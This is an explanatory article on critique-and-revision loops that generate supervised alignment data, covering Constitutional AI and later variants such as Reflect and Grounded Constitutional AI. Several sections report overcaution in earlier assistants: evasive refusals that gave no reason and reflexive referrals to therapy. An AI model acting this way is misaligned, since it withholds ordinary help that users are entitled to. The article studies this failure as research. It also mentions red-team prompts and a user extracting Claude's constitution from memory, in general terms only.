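# Critique-and-revision loops for generating supervised alignment data

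## Supervised fine-tuning, written principles and where the method came from

A critique-and-revision loop produces training data for a language model with very little human writing. The model answers a prompt, critiques its answer against a written principle (one instruction about what a good answer should do or avoid), and rewrites the answer to meet the principle. Developers then train a model on the rewritten answers so that it gives improved answers on the first try, without being shown the principle. The best-known version comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which published it in December 2022 as the first half of a training procedure called Constitutional AI. The "constitution" is the full set of principles that a developer uses for one model.

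### Learning from answers and learning from comparisons

A developer first *pretrains* a language model by splitting a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusting the model's parameters so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has no strong tendency to answer a question and may instead follow it with more questions.

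Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies that tendency. The training data are pairs: a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ that the developer wants the model to reproduce. Training makes $y$ more probable after $x$ by minimizing the next-token loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.05 it adds 3.0. Only the answer's tokens count. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, for example, masked out every token except the human demonstration, so a model learning to criticize a summary got no training signal from the summary itself.

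Minimizing this loss amounts to copying a teacher. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook on training language models, explains that the loss equals the teacher's entropy (how varied its answers are) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. The entropy does not depend on the student, so training can lower the loss only by bringing the student closer to the teacher. SFT therefore copies good and bad answers alike, and the result depends on who or what wrote $y$. In the early years people wrote it, and the critique-and-revision loop is one way of having a model write it instead.

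The other main way of shaping a model uses comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and developers train a preference model on the choices. Given a prompt and an answer, the preference model returns a score $r$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}.$$

A lead of one point means that people should choose $A$ about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In Anthropic's April 2022 RLHF paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, minus a tiny penalty for drifting away from the starting model. RLHF never shows the model a good answer,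 so the model has to happen to sample one before the reward can strengthen it. This is why Constitutional AI has a supervised stage.

### Evasive models and labels that nobody can read

Anthropic's April 2022 assistant learned from two collections of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they wrote red-team prompts, meant to draw harmful answers from the model, and chose the *more harmful* reply, because the researchers wanted to see how far people could push the model. The initial dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. The two kinds conflicted enough that a preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other.

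At an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy and professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. In the April paper, Bai and colleagues argued that this happened because a reply like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a red-team prompt, and learning to give it takes little more than recognizing harmful requests. Being helpful is harder to learn, so it lagged. The researchers wanted a model that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps tried to talk the person out of it, a behavior they nicknamed "hostage negotiation". But the crowdworkers had steered each red-team conversation toward the worse reply, so after the first turn the data contained almost no examples of declining well.

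*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) reported a second symptom of the problem. After one objectionable request, the assistant could get stuck for the rest of the conversation giving evasive answers, meaning refusals that give no reason and do not engage with the question. The paper traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasion, and said the instruction to pick the worse reply may have contributed.

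Neither cause is inherent in human feedback. The April paper already proposed a remedy that kept human labels, which was to ask crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead of the worst. Evasiveness alone is therefore a fairly weak argument for replacing those labels, since better instructions might have cured it. The better arguments concern the labels themselves. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of them, and a developer has to collect more when it changes its mind about what the model should do, which slows every experiment. The labels are also opaque even when a developer publishes them, because nobody can read tens of thousands of choices and state what they jointly reward. At Anthropic they were also a loose record of what the company itself would have chosen, since its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. By contrast, a person can read, dispute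 and edit a short list of principles.

### The two stages of Constitutional AI

The December 2022 procedure drops the human harmlessness labels and puts sixteen short principles in their place at each of its two stages.

The supervised stage begins with a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. The model responds to red-team prompts, and its drafts are typically quite harmful. It then criticizes and revises each draft over several rounds, and the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions. To keep the resulting model useful, they also train it on the helpful-only model's unrevised answers to ordinary requests for help. They call the resulting model SL-CAI.

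In the reinforcement learning stage, SL-CAI generates two answers to each red-team prompt. A separate feedback model receives the prompt, both answers and one principle, formatted as a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label. The researchers trained one preference model on 182,831 of these model-generated harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons. The rest of the procedure is RLHF, starting from SL-CAI.

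According to Bai and colleagues, the main purpose of the supervised stage is to shift the distribution of the model's answers easily, so that reinforcement learning needs less exploration and less time. Suppose the helpful-only model, asked how to break into a neighbor's wifi, gives a reasoned refusal once in a thousand attempts. Nearly all the samples in reinforcement learning would comply, and the preference model would mostly rank one harmful answer against another. After fine-tuning on revisions, reasoned refusals are common, so reinforcement learning can reward them. Bai and colleagues also suspected, but did not test, that having SL-CAI write the comparison pairs helps, because the preference model then trains on the kind of answer it will have to score early in reinforcement learning.

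The claim to have used no human labels for harm is accurate, but the method relied on other human input. Human helpfulness comparisons went into both the starting model and the final preference model. People wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and the researchers supplied worked examples of critiques and revisions to guide the model. They also say that they chose the principles ad hoc for research purposes.

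The final models were virtually never evasive, and crowdworkers judged them more harmless than the models trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the crowdworkers in these tests were told to prefer the more thoughtful and open reply when both were equally harmless, whereas the human-label models were trained on older comparisons collected without that instruction. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the label source (a model or a person) from the effect of the labelers' instructions.

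### Earlier work on advice, feedback and self-critique

Bai and colleagues name three earlier works whose methods they call "very similar" to the supervised stage, each of which included part of the critique-and-revision loop.

*Ethical-Advice Taker* (Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple way to steer a model by principle, which was to add a sentence of ethical advice to its input. The test questions had no right answer. One describes an atheist man getting off a flight to visit a Buddhist man, then asks which of them sneaked across the border illegally. A model that followed the advice should favor neither man. RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned to answer reading-comprehension questions, barely responded to the advice, and the largest version of another model, T5, did no better. After training on a few thousand examples of advice about religion, RoBERTa could follow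 new advice about religion and, to some extent, ethnicity, but it showed almost no improvement on gender. A loop that relies on showing a model a principle could not have worked with models like these.

Larger models were better at revising text as instructed. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) asked models in the GPT-3 family to delete particular offensive words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got it exactly right 38.5% of the time, the next size down 8.7%, and the two smallest about 1%, so the researchers used only the largest models for their main task, summarizing Reddit posts. They argued that the comparisons used in RLHF provide very little information for the human effort they take, and had people write feedback in ordinary prose instead. A model drafted a summary, a person wrote what was wrong with it, and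 the model produced 20 rewrites. The researchers used an automatic similarity measure to pick the rewrite closest to the feedback, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the selected rewrites.

This is already draft, critique, revision and SFT, with a human as the critic, and it took only 100 pieces of feedback. Human judges preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the unrevised drafts 57% of the time. The second comparison isolates the effect of revising, but it rests on 100 test posts with a standard error of five points, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. There is stronger evidence that the feedback shaped the revisions, since rewrites included points from it 72% of the time, against 15% when the model rewrote without seeing it.

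Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models to critique and rewrite summaries, using critiques and rewrites written by people. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When a summary contained a planted flaw, assisted readers caught it 45% of the time and unassisted readers 27%. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize. Only the larger models improved their summaries by rewriting them.

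They also found that, on the summarization task, a model's yes-or-no judgment about whether an answer had flaws was a better guide to quality than the critiques it wrote, and the gap did not shrink as models grew. A model can apparently detect a flaw in an answer and still fail to put it into words, which may limit methods that depend on written critiques.

Constitutional AI changed these methods mainly by removing the people who wrote the feedback. Scheurer and colleagues needed a person to comment on every draft. Saunders and colleagues trained their critics on a large set of human-written critiques, though they noticed that a model trained only to follow general instructions already wrote surprisingly helpful ones. Bai and colleagues asked a model that already followed instructions to find what was harmful in its own answer, using a general-purpose request and a handful of examples. This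 worked because models had become good enough at following instructions, an ability Zhao and colleagues had found lacking a year and a half earlier.

### Written constitutions in 2026

Training on model-written answers is now common. Lambert writes that synthetic data "has largely won" for SFT because strong models write better answers than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Synthetic data has replaced less of the human preference data, which the leading laboratories still treat as a competitive advantage.

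In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its constitution's list of standalone principles with a long essay that mostly gives reasons. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put its length at over 35,000 tokens. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, prefer cultivated judgment to strict rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions, because they think that training on even a narrow behavior can change a model's broader understanding of what it is. For example, they worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up might generalize to caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The over-trained models of early 2022 behaved in a similar way. They present the wider claim about generalization as their current understanding, and the constitution contains no experiment to support it.

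The document's role in training has also grown. In 2022 the principles guided the critiques and comparisons, but their text did not appear in the SFT pairs, which contained only prompts and answers. By late 2025 Anthropic had trained on the text itself. A user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of an earlier version from memory, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. Anthropic says that Claude now uses the constitution to write several kinds of training data, including material that teaches the constitution's content, conversations where it might apply, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers. The answers and rankings correspond to the two stages of the 2022 method.

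Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe the current recipe as a combination of documents about the constitution, SFT on answers that follow it, and a varied set of reinforcement learning environments. To build one of their SFT datasets, they had Claude reread each draft answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and then rewrite the answer.

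## One pass through the loop: draft, critique, revision

Anthropic's 2026 recipe still has Claude reread and rewrite a draft. The 2022 version of that step is short enough to follow line by line, and Bai and colleagues walk through it using the example of a user who wants to get into a neighbor's wifi.

### The wifi example

At the start, the model's context (the text it reads before writing) contains only the user's question. The model samples a draft, picking each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same question can produce a different draft each time. The researchers always sampled at temperature 1, which leaves those probabilities unchanged. In this draft, the model agrees to help and recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack.

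The researchers' code then follows the question and draft with a prewritten request for the model to identify specific ways the answer was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. In its critique, the model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The code then adds another prewritten request, for the model to rewrite the answer without any such content. In its revision, the model calls the hacking an invasion of the neighbor's privacy, strongly advises against it and mentions possible legal trouble.

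The researchers then pair the revision with the original question for training and discard the draft, the critique and both requests. In the resulting training example, a user asks for help with a break-in and the assistant immediately declines and explains why.

In this example, the revision keeps almost nothing from the draft. Its topic comes from the question, and its two reasons, privacy and legality, come from the critique. Other revisions are closer to edits. In one of the paper's worked examples, a user asks whether it is really necessary to ask for consent every time during sex, and the draft hedges. The revision replaces the hedge with a firm yes and keeps the draft's closing advice almost word for word.

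### The loop as an algorithm

Let $M$ be the helpful-only model and $x$ the prompt, which may be a whole conversation up to the user's latest message. Let $C$ be the constitution and $F$ a set of worked examples placed at the top of the context. Bai and colleagues count a critique request and its matching revision request together as one principle, so each principle $c$ has two parts, $c^{\text{crit}}$ and $c^{\text{rev}}$. One round then runs as follows:

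1. Sample a draft: $y_0 \sim M(\cdot \mid x)$.
2. Draw a principle $c$ at random from $C$.
3. Sample a critique: $k \sim M(\cdot \mid F, x, y_0, c^{\text{crit}})$.
4. Sample a revision: $y_1 \sim M(\cdot \mid F, x, y_0, c^{\text{crit}}, k, c^{\text{rev}})$.
5. Store the pair $(x, y_1)$.

The stored pair has the same format as the original prompt and draft, so the researchers can run another round by treating $y_1$ as the new draft and drawing a new principle.

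The steps also determine what the fine-tuned model copies. SFT pulls a model toward the distribution of its training answers, and after one round that distribution is

$$q(y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{y_0,\,k} M(y_0 \mid x)\, M(k \mid F, x, y_0, c^{\text{crit}})\, M(y_1 \mid F, x, y_0, c^{\text{crit}}, k, c^{\text{rev}}).$$

The distribution of revisions for a given prompt is an average over every principle, draft and critique that could have come up. The training pairs don't record which principle shaped which answer, so the fine-tuned model learns a blend of all of them. A developer who later wants to remove one principle has to generate the affected revisions again and retrain the model.

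### Why a helpful-only model writes the drafts

The same model writes the draft, the critique and the revision. It must be able to follow instructions, because the critique and revision requests are instructions. Bai and colleagues note that any model trained to follow instructions could serve as the starting point. They used one with no harmlessness training.

The loop needs drafts with flaws the critic can find. A critic looking for harm would find none in the evasive answers of Anthropic's earlier assistant, so the revisions would probably be just as evasive. The helpful-only model engages with the question but answers it badly, which gives the revision an answer to improve. Bai and colleagues found that the revised answers were rarely evasive. They did not run the loop on drafts from an evasive model, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

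Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar starting model in *Beyond Preferences*. The paper introduces Grounded Constitutional AI, which derives a constitution from people's reasons for preferring one answer to another and from their general wishes about AI. To test their constitution, the researchers ran a version of Anthropic's loop on 2,000 red-team prompts. They chose Mistral-Instruct v0.1, a small open model, because it followed instructions and had few safety guardrails. But when prompting for drafts, they asked the model for its "best safe answer". This works against their choice of model, because a draft that is already safe leaves the critic less to find.

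### Worked examples that keep critiques and revisions apart

Without examples in its prompt, the 2022 model sometimes wrote a revision where a critique belonged, or the reverse. This is not surprising, since by the revision step its context already holds a question, an answer, a critique and two sets of instructions. Bai and colleagues addressed the problem with few-shot prompting, placing a few completed examples in the same format before the real case. The model then tends to continue the pattern.

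The five examples include one about consent and one in which a user asks how to burn down a house for the insurance money. In the arson example, the draft lists methods before noting that arson is a crime. According to the critique, the model was wrong to help at all and to add the warning as an afterthought. The revision opens with an apology for agreeing to help.

Two of the examples start from a good draft. In one, a user who has lost his job plans to set fire to his boss's car, and the assistant has already talked him out of it and suggested a lawyer. The critique contains only approval, and the revision repeats the draft word for word. In the other, the assistant has already responded thoughtfully to a complaint about welfare recipients, and again nothing changes. In both, the model is instructed to identify specific ways in which the answer is harmful, even though the answer is good.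 Without these examples, the model would have had little reason to think it could leave an answer unchanged.

In the remaining example, the assistant has explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with too much confidence and cited an irrelevant theorem. The critique request asks whether the answer was truthful and suitably confident, and the revision drops the theorem and hedges the doubtful claims. This example shows that the same loop can work on honesty if someone rewrites the requests.

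The example critiques are not very careful. The arson critique contains the statement that arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for "condemned". The consent critique faults the assistant for not mentioning children, whom nobody had brought up, and the revision does not address this. A model that learns from such examples may learn that critiques can overreach and that revisions need not address them. Bai and colleagues found that the model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though they did not trace this to the examples.

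### How the loop chooses a principle

All sixteen of the 2022 principles concern harmlessness. Many are nearly the same, with slightly different lists of bad qualities. Some are narrower and cover gender bias, help with crime, whether the answer would suit young children, whether the user was trying to bait the assistant, and whether the answer resembles what a sensitive friend or therapist might offer. Two call for a polite response to harmful assumptions in the user's message, which pushes the revision toward explaining and away from a bare refusal.

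The code draws one of the sixteen principles uniformly at random in every round, without regard to the prompt or to earlier draws. Over the four rounds that Bai and colleagues ran, any given principle has a $1 - (15/16)^4$, or about 23%, chance of being drawn at least once, and about a third of prompts get some principle twice. If a draft had a problem that only one principle covered, the loop would usually miss it. This is less serious than it sounds because the general principles mention most of the same harms.

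Drawing principles at random also produces bad matches. In the paper's longest example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. In the third round, the model's critique is that the answer should say theft is illegal, and the model adds this in its revision. In the fourth round, its critique is that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, so it removes the statement. Nothing in the question suggests that a child is involved. The model had almost certainly drawn the principle about young children, and following it made the answer worse.

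Bai and colleagues also varied the number of principles and scored the resulting revisions with a harmlessness preference model. Adding principles did not noticeably raise the scores. In the text, they say they expected more principles to produce more varied behavior, which would help exploration in reinforcement learning, but they did not study this quantitatively. In the figure caption, they present the greater variety as a finding. The more cautious statement in the text is more reliable. A preference model scores one answer at a time, so its scores could not have measured variety across answers.

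That result doesn't show that the choice of principles is unimportant. All sixteen had the same broad aim, so a smaller set kept most of the content of the full one. Bell and colleagues compared constitutions that differed much more. The first was their own list of ten principles, which included avoiding false or harmful information and upholding ethical standards. They produced the second with an earlier method that infers principles from human choices alone, and its ten principles were about being clear, detailed and helpful, with nothing about harm. They trained a model on each constitution and gave both models 100 red-team prompts. The researchers themselves coded the answers, and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the first model's answers and 37% of the second's.

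Each constitution was tested in one training run, and the principles also guided a later stage of preference training, so the gap does not reflect the loop alone. It is still large enough to suggest that what the principles cover matters more than how many there are.

### Critiques as lists of required changes

In the 2022 loop, a critique is a paragraph of free text, and the model may use any amount of it in the revision. Grounded Constitutional AI also draws one random principle per prompt, but it prompts the model for a critique with two fields, a rationale and a list of short required changes. The revision prompt then contains the user's request, the draft and this critique, with an instruction to improve the answer using only the critique.

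That last prompt does not include the principle, so in the Grounded version the principle can affect the revision only through the critique. This makes the process easier to audit, because a reader can check each change against the list, but if the critique misses a problem, the revision will probably leave it in the answer. In the 2022 version, the revision request restates the principle, so a model can still fix the answer by following the request even if its critique was useless.

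For every principle, the revision prompt also includes an instruction to refuse unsafe requests and keep the answer short and clear. If the draw produces the principle about preferring natural expression to rigid structure, for example, a draft full of harmful advice could satisfy it, but the model would still have an instruction to refuse. Some of the harmlessness in the training data therefore comes from a line in the template that nobody would find by reading the constitution. This is a drawback for a method promoted on the grounds that people can read its principles. The 2022 procedure has less of this problem because its revision requests are part of the published principles.

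### Reflect: scoring a draft against every principle

Drawing one principle at a time makes each critique simple but leaves most of the constitution unused in any given round. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, put the whole constitution into every step. Reflect runs while a model is answering a user and needs no training, although its revisions can serve as SFT data afterwards. With the same notation, plus $s_i$ for the draft's score on principle $i$ and $\tau$ for a threshold, it works like this:

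1. The model writes a draft $y_0$ with the whole constitution $C$ and the user's prompt $x$ in its context.
2. The model reads $C$, $x$ and $y_0$ and gives the draft a score $s_i$ from 1 to 5 on each principle.
3. If every $s_i \geq \tau$, the user gets $y_0$.
4. Otherwise the model reads $C$, $x$, $y_0$ and the scores, and writes a critique $k$ followed by a revision $y_1$, which the user gets.

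Bell and colleagues set $\tau$ to 3, so only a score of 1 or 2 triggers a revision. Their running example is a user who asks where to buy a gun to protect a family. The constitution has four principles: consider differing cultural perspectives, keep to the role of an AI assistant, ask for missing context, and be concise. The draft mentions licensed dealers, sporting goods stores and gun shows, and tells the user to check local law. The model scores it 2 for perspectives, 4 for its role, 3 for missing context and 4 for concision. The 2 triggers a critique, where the model notes that the draft ignores how communities differ in their views of gun ownership. The revision adds a sentence about those differences.

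The example also shows that a threshold can let flaws through. The score of 3 for missing context just passes, and neither version asks where the user lives, though the answer depends on it. The revision is also about 70% longer than the draft, though the constitution calls for concision. Reflect can repeat the scoring and revising until the response passes on every principle, which might catch such side effects, but Bell and colleagues ran a single cycle in their experiments because one was often enough for constitutions of 5 to 12 principles.

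A single call to the model produces both the critique and the revision, which saves computation. The critique comes first so that it can shape the revision, since a language model generates each token based on the ones before it. The prompt includes one worked example, in which the user asks why people sleep, the draft neglects the principle of including an animal, and the revision compares sleep to a bear's hibernation. It also instructs the model not to over-correct or lose what was good in the draft.

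Scoring the draft first saves the work of revising one that already conforms, and avoids needless revision that can make a good answer worse. The 2022 loop always asks for a revision and relies on the worked examples to show the model that it may copy its draft unchanged. In Reflect, the model tended to report violations that a stronger LLM judge did not find, so some good drafts were still revised.

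Reflect also finds faulty drafts in a different way. Bell and colleagues ran it on commercial and open models that already had safety training, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such models rarely break familiar rules, so the researchers wrote principles that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as including postcolonial critiques or considering consequences for seven generations. Drafts often break these principles, so the critic has many faults to find. The experiments therefore test how well models follow unfamiliar instructions, which is a different task from removing harmful content.

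### Keep or revise

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, replaces the scores with a one-word verdict, KEEP or REVISE. It trains a model to run the whole loop by itself before answering, using examples written with a modified Reflect. The evaluating model reasons briefly about which principles a revision could meaningfully improve, then gives its verdict. Bell and colleagues found 1-to-5 ratings useful for fine control over the threshold, but inefficient and hard to calibrate for training a model to reason.

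Even after the scores were replaced, the decision to revise varied widely across models. When the researchers prompted five untrained models to follow this procedure on prompts chosen to be difficult, the share of drafts each model chose to revise ranged from 21% to 99%. All five had the same prompts and principles, so much of the difference must come from how readily each model finds fault with its own work, though some models surely wrote better drafts than others. A developer using such a check to generate training data should measure how often it leads to a revision before relying on it.

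Each training prompt came with 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125, which falls between the single principle of 2022 and Reflect's fixed constitution. As with Reflect, the model has to weigh several principles at once, but the set keeps changing, so it cannot simply memorize one list. The small model in training wrote the drafts, and the larger GPT-4.1 evaluated, critiqued and revised them. Because the small model no longer revised its own drafts, part of what it learned was GPT-4.1's judgment.

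### How the wording of a principle affects the critique

Researchers have rarely tested how a principle's wording affects critiques by changing only the wording. The closest evidence comes from the Reflect experiments, in which Bell and colleagues adapted Self-Refine for comparison. Self-Refine is a 2023 method in which a model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its own answer. With the original prompts, the model sometimes ignored the constitution and criticized answers for lacking qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which it had most likely learned to value in training.

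The researchers rewrote the prompts to list every principle, and instructed the model to organize its critique by principle and identify concrete gaps instead of vague concerns. They also replaced the worked examples. They report high performance afterwards, but they changed several things at once, so it is unclear which one helped. The incident shows that a model can read a principle and still criticize an answer by some other standard, which a developer would notice only by reading the critiques.

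A principle's wording can also make the critic apply it too literally. One of the Reflect constitutions requires the model to work major events from US history into its responses, with no exception for questions where they do not belong. When a parent asked about an allowance for chores, the draft scored 1 on this principle, and the revision added references to the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad. Another Reflect constitution calls for a historical parallel from outside the West "when applicable". That qualifier lets the critic skip a principle that does not fit, and it might have kept the grocery-store answer from being edited for children.

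Many of the sixteen critique requests from 2022 encourage the model to find fault. Some ask whether the answer is harmful, but others presume that it is. Four ask for the strongest argument or case the model can make, for example that something in the answer could count as misogynistic, which would likely produce overstated critiques. To reduce overreaction in the reinforcement learning stage, Bai and colleagues tried rewording the comparison principles to tell the model to avoid preachy or accusatory answers, and the results seemed better to them on inspection. None of the sixteen critique requests contains a similar caution.

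More systematic evidence exists for a neighboring task, choosing between two finished answers. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used 1,800 conversations in which people had already picked the better of two answers. They had Llama-3-8B, a small open model, choose again under each of 185 principles. Its choices matched the human ones 57.8% of the time on average, against 50% for chance. Positively worded principles ("choose the response that is most reliable") matched human choices more often than negative ones ("least unreliable"), with an odds ratio of 1.27. Principles about lasting traits did slightly worse than principles about specific behavior (odds ratio 0.95).

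Kyrychenko and colleagues describe the first result as a 27% higher likelihood of matching human preferences, but the figure is an odds ratio, so the 27% increase is in the odds, not the likelihood. If a negative principle matched the human choice 55% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.27 means a positive one would match it about 61% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the difference between traits and behavior is about one percentage point, which is too small to guide drafting.

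The pattern seemed to reverse once Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on the principles. They fine-tuned it on preferences that followed 58 Anthropic principles, then had a separate judge compare its answers with the untuned model's, one principle at a time. The fine-tuned model won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62% on caution about medical advice, both negatively worded. It won only about 25% on putting humanity first and on being friendly, both positively worded. The researchers suggest that clear prohibitions are easier for models to follow than broad ideals.

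The results in Kyrychenko and colleagues' own table are more mixed. The principle with the lowest win rate, on ethical sensitivity, is negatively worded, and a positive one about content safe for children did fairly well. The positive principles also tend to be more abstract, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of tone from that of vagueness, which may well matter more. They cite earlier work by Kundu and colleagues in which a few very general principles produced a fairly harmless assistant, while specific ones gave better control over finer points of behavior.

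None of these models wrote a critique or a revision. The results may not carry over to critiquing, because a critic has to say what is wrong with an answer, not just which of two answers is better. A negative principle describes the fault to look for, so it could be a better prompt for a critique than a positive one, even if it is a worse guide to human preferences.

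## Turning the revisions into a training set

Four rounds on one red-team prompt produce a draft, four critiques and four revisions. For their 2022 model, Bai and colleagues kept the prompt and the revisions for training and discarded the draft, the critiques and the principles. A developer can also train on the critiques.

### Why the trained model needs no principle

When the model writes a revision, its context contains a principle describing what to fix. The training pair omits the principle and puts the revision directly after the user's question. SFT makes the revision more probable in that position, and because the context no longer contains an instruction to avoid harm, the behavior has to come from the model's parameters. After enough pairs, a question about getting into a neighbor's wifi is enough to produce a reasoned refusal. This training format matches actual use, where users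 ask questions without attaching a principle.

If the researchers had left the principles in the pairs, the model could have learned to refuse only when given a principle that requires it, and might then have behaved much worse without one. Sometimes a developer wants the model to work both with and without principles in its context. When Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 1,664 answers revised with Reflect, they left a prompt containing the constitution in half of the training examples because they also wanted to run Reflect on the fine-tuned model, and Reflect always puts the constitution in the context.

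The developer also has to leave out the draft. SFT trains the model to copy whatever is in the answer, so a pair that included the draft would teach it to write the harmful answer first. The same problem arises when a red-team prompt is a partial conversation in which a crowdworker has already baited the assistant into a harmful reply. Unless the developer excludes that reply from the loss, the model will learn to imitate it.

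The revision must also make sense as a first answer, and models don't always write it that way. The company Hugging Face reproduced the method with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), and some revisions opened with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response". A model trained on these would announce a revision to a user who had never seen a draft. Hugging Face reduced the problem by writing its own worked examples. In Grounded Constitutional AI, Bell and colleagues used the revision prompt to tell the model not to refer to the initial answer.

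Telling a model to leave out conversational remarks is not always enough. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human-made with model-made training data. They told their generator not to write remarks like "Certainly! Here's a Reddit-style post", but it still did, so they removed them with pattern-matching rules.

### What went into the 2022 dataset

Bai and colleagues started with 42,496 human-written red-team prompts. They generated another 140,335 by showing a pretrained model examples, so the model wrote about 77% of the total. People wrote all the prompts for ordinary help. The helpful-only model answered each of these twice, and the researchers used its answers unrevised.

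| Prompts | Number | Answers per prompt | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team, human-written | 42,496 | 4 revisions | 169,984 | 17% |
| Red-team, model-written | 140,335 | 4 revisions | 561,340 | 56% |
| Helpfulness, human-written | 135,296 | 2 unrevised answers | 270,592 | 27% |
| Total | 318,127 | | 1,001,916 | 100% |

Revisions therefore make up 731,324 examples, or 73% of the set. Their share of the influence on training was probably smaller, because the loss adds up over tokens. Revisions like the one in the wifi example are two or three sentences long, and answers to requests for help are often longer.

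The researchers trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) at a constant learning rate of half the pretraining rate. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so if every example filled one sequence, training took about 980 parameter updates.

These counts assume that all four revisions for each prompt went into training, but the paper is inconsistent about this. According to its introduction, the researchers fine-tuned on the final revised responses, but according to its method section, they used the revisions from all the steps. The method section is more likely to be right, because the paper also describes a series of models trained on one to four rounds, each using every revision up to and including its last round.

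The difference matters to anyone copying the recipe. With only the final revisions, there would be 182,831 harmlessness examples instead of 731,324, and they would make up 40% of the mix instead of 73%. It also changes what the model copies. If $q_n(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of revisions after round $n$, then training on all four rounds pulls the model toward

$$\bar{q}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} q_n(y \mid x).$$

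In the grocery-store example, the first two revisions differ by only a few words, the third urges the user more strongly not to commit a crime, and an ill-suited principle made the fourth worse. All four count equally in the training set, which limits the damage from a bad last round but also dilutes whatever the later rounds improve.

### Why a pretrained model, and why helpful answers

The paper is also inconsistent about which model the researchers fine-tuned. The abstract says it was the original model, which would be the helpful-only model that wrote the drafts, but the introduction and method section say it was a pretrained model. Later reproductions also fine-tune a pretrained model. Hugging Face had Mistral's instruction-following model write the revisions and then trained Mistral's base model on them. NVIDIA's tutorial on using the method with its own training software uses the same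 two models in the same roles.

Bai and colleagues don't explain why they fine-tuned a pretrained model instead of the helpful-only model. A plausible reason is that RLHF had trained the helpful-only model to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning would have had to undo that. The paper's RLHF models also started from pretrained models, which makes the comparison between the two methods cleaner.

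The drawback is that a pretrained model has not learned to be helpful either. If it trained only on revisions, nearly every example would show an assistant declining or correcting the user, and the model would probably learn to respond this way to any question. The dataset includes the 270,592 unrevised answers, in the paper's words, "to retain helpfulness as much as possible". A pretrained model also gets most of its helpfulness from them. Combining both kinds of example in one dataset lets the model learn which requests call for a refusal.

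Bai and colleagues did not test other proportions. Hugging Face did, combining varying amounts of revision data with all of UltraChat, a large set of helpful conversations, to keep the revisions from weakening the model. It measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that an LLM judge grades from 1 to 10. Adding 15% of the revision data raised the score from about 6.25 to about 6.38, and adding more raised it further. (Hugging Face's post gives 15% as 32,000 examples, but the whole SFT set has only 21,300 rows, so the figure is probably 3,200.) Hugging Face suspected that the score rose because the strong model that wrote the revisions passed on some of its general ability. The result shows that revisions need not make a model less helpful, but it does not show that making answers safer makes them more helpful.

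Recent datasets are much smaller and still mix alignment data with other data. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on 5,104 examples, made up of 2,052 questions to which a constitution applied, 2,052 math problems and 1,000 coding problems. The model answered the constitution questions with the constitution in its prompt and no draft to revise, then trained on those answers without the constitution. In a related setting, researchers at Anthropic have used an agent that mixes in a significant volume of standard post-training data and searches for the best percentage.

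### Filtering out bad revisions

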